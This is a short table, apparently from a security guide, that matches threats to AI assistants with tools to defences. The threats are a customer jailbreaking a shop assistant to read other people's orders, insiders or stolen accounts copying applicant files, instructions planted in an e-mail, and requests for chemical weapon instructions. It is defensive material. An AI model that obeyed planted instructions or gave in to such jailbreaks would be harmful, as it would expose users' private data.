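| User with few rights | A customer jailbreaks a shop's assistant to read strangers' orders | Stops the attack | Permission checks on every tool, with monitoring of failed requests |
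| User with many rights | A recruiter, or a thief with her password, copies every applicant's file | Passes, because the account has access | Narrower rights for each task, limits on quantity, a second person's approval and account monitoring |
| Third-party attacker | An outsider plants instructions in an e-mail to an employee | Limits the loss to what the victim may read | Rules that follow the data, limits on destinations, narrower rights and the user's confirmation |
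| Harmful text | A user asks for instructions for a chemical weapon | Nothing, because no tool is involved | Safety training and classifiers, supported by rate limits, account monitoring and bans |
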